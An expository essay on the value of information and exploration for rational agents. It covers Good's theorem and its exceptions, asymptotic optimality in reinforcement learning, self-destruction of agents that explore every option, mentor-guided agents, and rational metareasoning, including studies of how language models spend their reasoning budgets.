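An agent that lacks this trust may still want to gather free information before some decisions. Pettigrew imagines an investigator who can question the loyal assistant of a chief executive suspected of fraud. The assistant will name the culprit if it is one of two other executives, but will blame those two if it is the chief executive. The interview is useful if nobody could prosecute the chief executive anyway, but it can do harm if a false accusation would have serious consequences.

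Ahmed and Salow offer a weaker principle that holds in all these cases where reading fails. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. The agent picks the rule beforehand, and "do the same whatever the answer" is always one of the available rules, so it can't expect to do worse, given its current beliefs. Looking is usually a way to follow the best rule. But the clock-watcher's later beliefs would lead her to follow a bad one, and a machine set to bet against those beliefs would win 40 cents every time.

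### Agents without exact probabilities

Some agents refuse free information even though they can interpret it perfectly. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. The agent can accept a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

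The probability of black is exactly 1/2, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means a surplus in the other. The bet is therefore worth 1. Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin selected. Whether it is X or Y, the probability of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this widening of beliefs dilation.

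The effect of this information depends on how the agent chooses. Under a rule called gamma-maximin, the agent takes the act whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. After the agent learns which urn it is, the bet's lowest possible expected utility is −1, so the agent refuses the bet and gets 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning.

Good's proof uses a single set of probabilities for every possible result, whereas the gamma-maximin agent in effect uses a different set for each. If it learns that the urn is X, it guards against X holding only white marbles, and if it learns that the urn is Y, it guards against Y holding only white marbles, although both can't be true. An agent that regarded every division of the marbles as equally likely would still value the bet at 1 after learning the urn, so it would have no reason to avoid the information.

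Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also argue that agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant. Bradley and Steele identify three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise beliefs are rational, and every plausible rule for acting on imprecise beliefs allows such payments. They weaken the first claim. Under the rule they prefer, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better according to every probability in the set. An agent following this rule is allowed to pay to avoid free evidence but never has to, and they cite earlier work showing that no other rule does better in this respect. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld blames the gamma-maximin rule itself.

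Exact probabilities don't always prevent the problem. Suppose an agent thinks that two whole numbers have each been picked with every number equally likely. Before seeing either, it gives the second an even chance of being larger. Seeing any first number makes it certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first. It would then pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the second is larger, though it valued that bet at 50 cents before looking. Seidenfeld, with Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish, has studied cases like this one. Such cases require infinitely many possible results and probabilities that break the usual rule for adding up infinitely many chances.

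### Agents that dislike risk

An agent that maximises expected utility can be cautious about money, as the prospector was. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that an agent may reasonably be cautious about chances too. In her theory, risk-weighted utility, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability, so a 0.4 chance counts as 0.16.

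In the earlier choice between a safe 50 and a 0.4 chance of 100, this agent would refuse the 80 per cent accurate test, which is worth 10 to an agent that maximises expected utility.

| Plan | Possible outcomes | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe act at once | 50 for certain | 50 | 50 |
| Use the 80 per cent test first | 100 (0.32), 50 (0.56), 0 (0.12) | 60 | 43.8 |
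| Ask a clairvoyant first | 100 (0.40), 50 (0.60) | 70 | 58 |

The test would do no harm if the agent could commit itself to the safe act. But a favourable result raises the risky act's chance of success to 0.73 and its value to the agent to 53, so the agent would choose it. Before the test, the agent wouldn't accept a 12 per cent chance of ending up with nothing in return for the possible gain.

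Good proves his theorem by finding the best act for each result separately and adding up the values. Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting the best tax rates for each American state separately. That works if the government wants only to maximise total income, but if it also wants equality across the country, it has to consider all the states together, just as the cautious agent has to consider all the outcomes of a plan together.

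Many people's choices fit such a theory better than expected utility. In the Allais paradox, people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No agent that maximises expected utility can have both preferences. People with both preferences would sometimes pay to avoid learning part of the lottery's result before they choose.

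A critic can object that a bookmaker who knew this could charge them $1 to keep quiet, leaving them with a gamble they could have had for free. Defenders answer that the gamble wasn't available for free. The agents knew they would choose differently if they heard the news, so the dollar bought them something they wanted. Some also argue that a rational agent can keep to its original plan when the news arrives, in which case hearing it would do the agent no harm.

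Rejecting these theories simply because they sometimes advise against free evidence would be circular. Evidence that doesn't settle a question can point the wrong way, and the claim that its benefits always outweigh this risk comes from expected utility theory itself. The dollar lost to the bookmaker is a better objection, because the agent could avoid the loss by keeping to a plan, but it counts equally against having preferences that change so predictably.

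### How far the reason to look extends

Most of these exceptions don't depend on what the agent wants. The clearest exceptions that do are goals that involve the agent's own ignorance, such as enjoying a surprise. For other goals, an agent still has a general reason to take free information if it maximises expected utility with exact, well-behaved probabilities and trusts its later beliefs, and if neither the act of looking nor anyone's reaction to it affects the outcome. An agent that uses evidential decision theory also needs to check that its choices don't provide evidence about the state of the world.

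Agents that use gamma-maximin, weigh risk as Buchak describes or expect to misread their evidence have to judge case by case whether to accept free information. But if they can read a complete answer correctly, they still want it when it is free and nobody else reacts. If an observation reveals which act is best, choosing after it is at least as good in every possible state as choosing without it, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to refuse. The cautious agent in the table would consult the clairvoyant, and the agent with the urns would learn the colour of the marble. They may refuse partial information, which is what most real observations provide.

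## Whether ceasing to explore is a mistake, and what preventing it costs

A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring while it is still wrong about its environment, and so stay wrong forever. Some theorists see this as a defect and have designed agents that never stop exploring, but in a dangerous enough world those agents end up destroyed or crippled.

### An agent that stops for good reasons

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simple example. At each step, an agent can press a safe button, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or a risky one, which gives 0 until a certain step and 1 from then on. The agent doesn't know when this switch happens, and thinks there is an even chance that it never will. It assigns a probability of 1/4 to the switch happening at step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on.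 Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

At step 0, pressing the safe button forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the risky button and fails, it gets nothing now and 1/2 per step afterwards, which is worth 0.45. Trying the risky button is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every date up to step 100 and raises the probability that the date will never come to 102/103. Another try, however long the agent waits, is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. The agent should press the safe button forever. (By the same calculation, even a failure at step 8 would have been enough, because it leaves only a 1 in 11 chance that the date will ever come.)

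If the date is in fact step 200, the agent will earn 1/2 per step forever when it could have earned 1. The agent reasoned correctly, and the odds against this outcome were 102 to 1.

### Three versions of eventual success

By the standard of asymptotic optimality, this agent is a failure, because its shortfall from the best value still achievable never goes to zero. Theorists use three versions of the standard, each of which an agent must meet in every environment of a class:

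- Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to go to zero with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero, again with probability 1. The agent may go on making bad mistakes forever if they take up a vanishing share of its time.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected shortfall at step *t* to go to zero as *t* grows. The agent may go on making bad mistakes forever if they become less and less likely.

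*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates the first two. One arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its average shortfall goes to zero, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the shortfall is at least 0.1 at each of those steps.

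Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy passes the strong test in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* explains that randomness helps because an agent can explore with probability 1/*t* at step *t*. The chance of exploring then goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

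All three versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent that destroys itself on the first step therefore passes all of them, because no policy could get it any reward afterwards.

### Ways to keep exploring

Thompson sampling needs little change to work in general environments. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it over a period that covers nearly all of the agent's discounted future reward, and then draws again. The probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward its best policy brings. If the agent draws a false environment in which it expects more reward, it follows the best policy for that environment and finds out that the expectation was wrong.

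Thompson sampling fails the strong test because the agent commits to each draw. Leike and colleagues describe a world where testing a possible improvement takes two steps. After taking the first, the agent always takes the second, even though turning back would be better. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at that point is at least 0.045, and this happens infinitely often.

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent. At every step it calculates how much information it could gain over its horizon if it sought nothing else. If this exceeds a threshold, it only explores for that whole period. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold gradually falls to zero, so the agent can't ignore even a small amount of information forever. *AIXIjs* describes the result as bursts of exploration when the agent's beliefs favour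 exploring.

Inq, the "inquisitive" agent of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, considers expeditions of every length, where an expedition is the most informative plan for that number of steps. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to follow it, up to a limit of 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) for an expedition of *m* steps. The limit is 1/2 for one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue, so it chooses a given three-step expedition three times in a row with probability at most (1/36)³, or 1 in 46,656. Exploring this way is slow, but it avoids the commitment that makes Thompson sampling fail the strong test.

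The proof that Inq succeeds relies on Inq having only finitely many bits of information to gain, like a knowledge-seeking agent with finite initial uncertainty. If some expedition stayed informative forever, Inq would complete such expeditions infinitely often and gain more than this finite amount. Every expedition therefore eventually becomes uninformative. Inq can then predict the results of any plan of limited length, and it chooses the best one.

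Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a much simpler method. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random.

Keeping this probability fixed matters in general environments. Suppose an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that takes it with probability 1/*t* has a 29 per cent chance of never taking it, while an agent with a fixed probability is equally likely to take it each time it appears. But AIQI never stops making random mistakes, so its shortfall can become small but need not vanish. To guarantee a final shortfall of at most 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires AIQI to explore on at most one step in 1,000.

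The table gives the guarantees, which differ in the discounting they allow.

| Agent | Version of asymptotic optimality | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any, if the weights on future rewards have a finite sum |
| BayesExp | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | Strong | Horizon stays bounded, as with a fixed discount factor |
| AIQI | Strong, to within a chosen margin | Fixed discount factor, or weights that fall faster |

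Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues describe it that way. BayesExp needs its condition because each burst of exploration lasts a whole horizon. If an agent weights the reward at step *t* by 1/*t*², the period that covers 99 per cent of the remaining value is about 99 times the agent's age, so one burst could last far longer than the agent's entire past. Inq's designers suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can pass the strong test, because distant consequences might come to matter faster than the agent can learn about them. AIQI's guarantee also assumes that its set of possible predictors includes a correct one, which is demanding because the correct predictions depend on AIQI's own behaviour.

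Another approach is optimism, in which the agent acts as though the most favourable environment it still finds plausible were the real one. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism is weakly asymptotically optimal only in a restricted set of environments.

No computable policy can pass the strong test in every computable environment, so Inq is an ideal, like AIXI. Its designers tested an approximation in small grids with one source of reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, it again matched BayesExp but beat Thompson sampling. The programs could plan only six steps ahead, and the Thompson sampler moved at random whenever the reward in its sampled environment was more than six steps away.

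### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because a trap might contain treasure. Cohen and colleagues later proved a theorem to this effect, assuming that the agent can't keep getting near-maximum rewards forever in its true environment. This No Heaven Assumption still allows occasional maximum rewards, even infinitely many.

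Their first step is the Try Everything lemma. It applies to any plan a computer could follow, any number of steps, and any situation that a computer could recognise and that recurs infinitely often. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow the plan for that many steps from that situation infinitely often. The proof for a one-step plan is as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries the plan only five times, although the situation keeps recurring.
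2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth try. After that, every reward is the maximum. If a computer can simulate the real world, it can simulate this one too.
3. The agent never makes a sixth try, so it sees exactly the same things in both worlds and acts in the same way.
4. In the second world, each time the situation recurs, the agent is one action away from the maximum reward forever. By the No Heaven Assumption, what it actually gets is worth less than that by some fixed margin. Its shortfall therefore never goes to zero in the second world, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

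The same argument applies to longer plans, one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first two steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from completing the third.

The theorem about destruction follows quickly. Suppose some recurring situation always offers a plan with at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent will carry out that plan again and again. It has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 separate attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and there is no limit on the number of attempts. More generally, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success.

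If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself. They compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. A chess program that has never been able to destroy itself isn't incapacitated in this sense.

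The theorem also covers weakly optimal agents, but only if the opportunities keep making up a positive share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

Exploring less and less often doesn't keep the agent alive. If it tries a fatal action with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, its risk of dying at step 1,000 is only 0.1 per cent. But an agent alive at step 1,000 has about an even chance of reaching step 2,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching step 1,000,000.

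However, the theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction will take in a particular environment. An agent might explore so cautiously that it does a great deal of useful work before it is destroyed. The result is therefore a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal, but weak evidence about how dangerous a given amount of exploration is over a limited lifetime.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

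Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would. Sometimes it lets a mentor, who might be a human, choose for it. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment and how the mentor behaves. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee consults the mentor less and less often.

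If Mentee's horizon is bounded, the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. It can outperform the mentor by combining what it has learned into a plan that the mentor never followed. But it may never discover a good option that the mentor doesn't try, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap got a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than its mentor, and better than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps. These results are averages over 20 runs in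 a world designed to penalise reckless exploration, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how Mentee would do elsewhere.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. Mentee can also enter a trap while pursuing reward, if it wrongly concludes that an action the mentor never took is good. A mentor who vetoed dangerous actions would be better, but only if they could recognise the danger in time. People avoid many complicated and unfamiliar actions without knowing which would be fatal.

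### Which standard should decide

By the agent's own prior, exploring more than the Bayes-optimal policy does can never increase expected reward, because that policy already has the highest expected reward, and it can reduce it a lot. Leike and colleagues consider a set of bandit problems that we can illustrate with 101 arms. The first arm gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown arm gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that always pulls the first arm gets 1 less in total than someone who knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less.

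But the agent that stays with the first arm falls short by 0.01 per pull forever, so unlike Thompson sampling, it isn't asymptotically optimal. The two standards give different results because the first weighs the reward lost by searching against what the agent believes it might find, while the second ignores any loss that eventually stops.

The best argument for the second standard is that the first depends on the prior, which can be as bad as the dogmatic prior. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike examines eight ways of judging an agent in an unknown environment and concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only one that is objective, achievable and not satisfied by every policy.

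Asymptotic optimality is an objective standard, but that doesn't make it worth meeting. It sets no deadline, so an agent can do badly for a billion steps and still meet it. It also fits poorly with discounting, since an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 puts almost all of its weight on the next 44 steps, while the standard concerns only behavior in the limit. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because every remaining policy is then equally bad.

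One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump. The agent with two buttons faces the same choice with lower stakes, since it loses only half a reward if a press fails. To justify another try, it needs more than a 1 in 11 chance that the button now works. If a failed press destroyed the agent, it would need more than an even chance.

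Ceasing to explore is therefore not a mistake in the agent's reasoning, but a designer who distrusts the prior and wants success in every environment would consider it a failure. To prevent it, the designer must accept some loss of expected reward, though the loss need not be large by the agent's own prior. Leike and colleagues point out that a Thompson sampler can include its own overall forecast among the environments it draws from. If it gives that forecast a weight of 0.999, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99.9 per cent of its draws and still explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in mean. If the environment contains fatal dangers within the agent's reach, however, even rare exploration can eventually destroy the agent.

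### A separate drive or a better prior

These results give only limited support to the claim that an agent needs a separate drive to explore. Success in every environment requires more exploration than maximising expected reward provides, but BayesExp and Inq are the only agents in the table that seek information for its own sake. Thompson sampling always pursues reward in some environment it thinks possible, and AIQI acts at random. A designer can therefore meet the standard without making the agent value knowledge. However, an agent that cares only about its own expected reward has no reason to do the extra exploration.

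A better prior wouldn't make AIXI meet the standard either. Orseau's proof covers every universal prior that stays fixed from the start, and Kim and Lee cite a more general result. For any limit below 1/4, every deterministic agent, including AIXI, has some computable environment in which its shortfall never settles below that limit.

A better prior can change where the agent fails. Suppose the agent with two buttons instead believed that, as long as the risky button hasn't started giving reward, it has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each step. After every failed try, the probability that the button had started would slowly rise again, and the Bayes-optimal agent would try it every 17 steps until it gave reward. If the button started giving reward at step 200, this agent would find out within 17 steps. But if the button never started, the agent would lose about 6 per cent of its reward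 forever, whereas the original agent eventually loses nothing.

A designer who knows something about the environment can choose between these failures, and may not need the agent to succeed in every computable world. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, adding exploration is a reasonable precaution against a bad prior. Leike and colleagues prove that in such environments, with suitable discounting, the average reward lost per step goes to zero for an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean. If some mistakes are fatal, improving the prior or providing a mentor is safer. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents try to arrange the world so that a child who explores may break an arm but not a neck.

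## Whether a limited agent can calculate when to look and when to think

A designer who gives a limited learner a taste for novelty assumes that it can't work out for itself when exploring would help. If the learner could estimate this accurately with little computation, it wouldn't need the taste for novelty. The learner faces the same problem in deciding when to think, because thinking also takes time and may not improve the decision. Rational metareasoning, the theory of such estimates, treats each step of thought as an action that takes time and has an expected benefit.

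Choosing what to think about can save a lot of work. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, recall that the computer Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 games to 2.5. Kasparov examined about three a second, so he must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine.

### What a step of thought is worth

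Suppose a program values move A at 10 and move B at 9, and can analyse B further before it moves. The analysis will produce a new estimate of B. The program expects this estimate to follow a bell curve with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 3. If the new estimate is below 10, the program plays A anyway and has gained nothing. If it is above 10, the program switches to B and gains the difference. With *d* for the gap between the moves and *s* for the spread, the average gain is

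*s* × [φ(*d*/*s*) − (*d*/*s*)(1 − Φ(*d*/*s*))],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

| Spread of the new estimate | Chance that B overtakes A | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.00003 |

Cutting the spread to a tenth of its size reduces the value of the analysis by a factor of more than 20,000. If the time it takes is worth 0.1, the program should analyse B when the spread is 3 and play A at once in the other two cases. Analysing A with a spread of 3 would also be worth 0.76, because it might show that A is worse than B.

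In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing to think optimally, minus the cost of all that thinking. Subtracting the cost of one analysis from the gains in the table gives one-step, or "myopic", estimates, which assume that the agent will act straight after this computation.

The idea dates from 1968, when Matheson's *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation* used the decision analysis behind Howard's bidding example to choose between ways of analysing a bid, such as random simulation and numerical calculation. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in the same way. He later used the term "type II rationality" for agents that optimally solve the problem of what to compute before they act.

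*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) applies the idea to reasoning in general. In its example, a waiter brings three dishes to three people and learns who ordered the first two. Countless conclusions follow from what he has heard, but he draws the one that tells him where to put the third dish. On this view, an inference is a means to a goal, as the prospector's sounding was.

### Deciding again after every step

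In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) model the choice of what to think about as a Markov decision process. The state is the list of computation results so far. At each step the agent can run another computation or stop and take the option that currently looks best. The best policy maximises the expected utility of the chosen option minus a fixed penalty *c* for each computation.

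Choosing which option to simulate before acting resembles a bandit problem, with simulations in place of pulls. But pulling a poor arm sacrifices reward, while simulating a poor option takes no more computation than simulating a good one. An agent that follows rules designed for bandits therefore simulates unpromising options too little. Those rules also don't specify when to stop thinking and act.

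On average, the best policy runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the earlier choice between a safe 50 and a 0.4 chance of 100, perfect information was worth 20. If *c* is 1 per simulation, the agent should expect to run at most 20 simulations.

In a particular case the agent may run many more simulations. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that pays 1 with a known probability of 1/2 and another that pays 1 with probability 1/3 or 2/3, which the agent thinks equally likely. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. If a simulation costs 0.005, the best plan is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. A pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which returns the agent to its original beliefs. It can't recover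 what it has spent, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. About 1 time in 660, the agent spends more than 0.083, the value of knowing the option's true probability at the outset.

Hay and colleagues also show that a Gittins index may not exist for choosing what to think about. Suppose X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case, and learning either value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If the agent also has a third option worth 0, it should examine X first, for an expected net gain of 0.05 versus 0.01 for starting with Y. If the third option is worth 1, it should start with Y, for a gain of 0.20 versus 0.14. Since X and Y haven't changed, no score computed separately for each could produce both orders. An index worked for the boxes because the agent had to open a box before it could keep the contents, but here it can take X or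 Y without examining it.

### When only several steps together help

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on how language models monitor their own reasoning, points out that a computation can also be valuable because it makes later computations worthwhile. One-step estimates miss this value. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. Evacuating costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that suffers serious damage costs 20. The table applies their figures to a single city.

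| Simulations so far, all showing no serious damage | Probability of serious damage | Expected cost of staying | Cost of evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.67 | 1 |

One simulation can at best make staying as good as evacuating, so its one-step value is zero before costs. A manager who relied on that estimate would run no simulations. But two simulations will both show no serious damage with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and staying then saves 0.33, so together they are worth 0.285 before costs.

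Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, described the one-step assumption as "untenable in general". Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends more thinking, the best policy does too, so when the rule errs, it stops too early. They propose a "blinkered" rule that considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. In the tornado example, an agent using this rule would recognize the value of simulating the same city a second time.

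### Programs that choose what to compute

Even one-step estimates can improve a program's play. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues tested estimates that allow for several further simulations. With 25 options and between 200 and 2,000 simulations, using these estimates always led to considerably better choices than a standard bandit rule. They then added the estimates to a strong program for nine-by-nine Go. The program used them to choose which moves to simulate, stopped when no further simulation seemed worthwhile, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. With an allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the original version. Saving simulations helped less when the allowance was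 very small, because stopping early led to poor moves, and when it was very large, because extra simulations added little.

Callaway and colleagues had a program learn to estimate the value of thinking. Before costs, the value of a computation and the thinking that follows it lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information. The program takes a weighted average of such quantities, subtracts a weighted cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error. The table gives its average scores, after subtracting the cost of thinking, for choosing among two to five options and for planning a route with unknown rewards.

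| Rule for thinking | Choosing an option | Planning, per move |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Known only for short routes |
| Learned estimate | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned estimate did almost as well as the best possible rule at choosing, and it reached 98.4 per cent of the best score on short routes. These problems are small, and the program had an exact description of how each computation would change its beliefs. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent with that knowledge can use little computation to estimate the value of thinking, but they don't show that an agent can learn such a description.

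### Language models with a shared budget

Large language models that reason at length before answering face this problem whenever time or money is short. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes their tendency to overthink as a failure of metareasoning and proposes a separate controller that reassesses the value of further reasoning as the model works.

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can divide their effort sensibly. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showing the points for each question and limiting the total reasoning per exam. A good strategy would favour questions that offered many points for little work. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and took almost no account of the points. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions they worked on overlapped with the best choices by 59 per cent,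 the same as chance. They also spent 32 per cent of their reasoning on questions they had failed even when allowed far more reasoning.

Telling the models to plan didn't solve the problem. In the 20-question exams, five of the models worked on 54 per cent of the questions instead of 40 per cent, but they still didn't favour the more valuable ones. All seven scored lower on these exams than when they answered each question separately with a twentieth of the budget. Answering separately also keeps one question from interfering with another, so poor allocation may not explain the whole difference. An agent can therefore reason well about a problem and still be unable to judge whether it is worth the time.

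Designers can try to add this ability. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and to decide whether to attempt it, then train them further under a strict limit on total reasoning. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) explicitly decides what work to do next. It did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. But it also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work rather than from choosing work better.

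### Thinking about whether to think

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could save an amount straight away, or first choose a method for deciding. She could also think about how to choose a method, then about how to do that, and so on without end. If every rational choice required a rational choice at the next level, she could never begin.

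Some theorists reply that the series of problems approaches a limit that includes every level, and that the agent should do whatever is best there. Others look for a level beyond which further reflection always leads to the same act. Thorstad objects that such models do not much resemble the problems limited agents face, since each level is much harder to solve than the last and soon adds little benefit. The limit may also lack a sensible solution. In one model by Philippe Mongin, a solution exists only if the agent does the same thing whatever the world is like.

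Both replies judge an act by the deliberation that led to it. Thorstad thinks we should judge the two separately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. It may be rational to trust quick answers in general, because checking every one would waste a lot of effort, but this answer is still wrong.

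In practice, an agent can avoid the regress by applying a quick rule without evaluating it first. Evolution, a designer or past experience can supply the rule. In the full tornado problem, the manager has 24 hours to simulate 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Callaway and colleagues' program chose each city in a few thousandths of a second. Even when they allowed 3.6 seconds per choice, the delay reduced the day's total by at most one simulation, and the program's choices always beat dividing the simulations equally among the cities. They caution that the computation metareasoning requires often outweighs its benefit. It is worthwhile when the thinking it directs takes much more computation than choosing what to think about. The regress is therefore a serious objection to the ideal of perfect rationality at every level, but a weak objection to using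 rough estimates.

### Learning without new evidence

Good's theorem assumes an agent whose probabilities obey the standard laws, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. Such an agent already knows every digit of pi and the best move in every chess position, so it gains nothing by thinking.

A real person doesn't know whether the thousandth digit of pi is odd or even. If someone offers her $1 for the right answer, guessing is worth 50 cents on average, so working out the digit correctly would add another 50 cents. Good introduced "dynamic probabilities", which can change through thought alone, to describe people like her. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem still applies to her if she trusts her later probabilities, because it requires nothing else.

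This answers most of the objection but weakens the theorem's foundation, because Savage's argument for maximising expected utility assumes probabilities that obey the standard laws, and a limited agent's don't. Someone who tends to talk herself into believing what she wants also lacks the necessary trust, and may do better to guess.

### The odd patch of dirt

Some benefits are so hard to foresee that calculating them may seem impossible. Soares and Yudkowsky discuss this objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. In their example, someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs just because she wants to know what's there, though she has no reason to think it matters, and finds buried treasure. It seems an agent without curiosity would have walked past.

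They reply that people aren't equally curious about everything. We are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about finding our hand still attached to our wrist in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions because some kinds of surprise were useful more often than others. An agent could study past cases, learn which kinds of information tend to prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and look for them without feeling curious. It might always investigate squawking, check odd patches only when this takes little effort, and adjust the policy as it learns what works.

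The textbook formula for the value of information adds up the benefits of each possible answer. The agent can't list all the possible answers here, but it can estimate an average from similar cases. Suppose three of 400 unusual patches hid something worth 200 minutes of work and the rest hid nothing. Checking a patch is then worth 3 × 200 ÷ 400 = 1.5 minutes on average, so the agent should check the next one if that takes one minute but not if it takes two.

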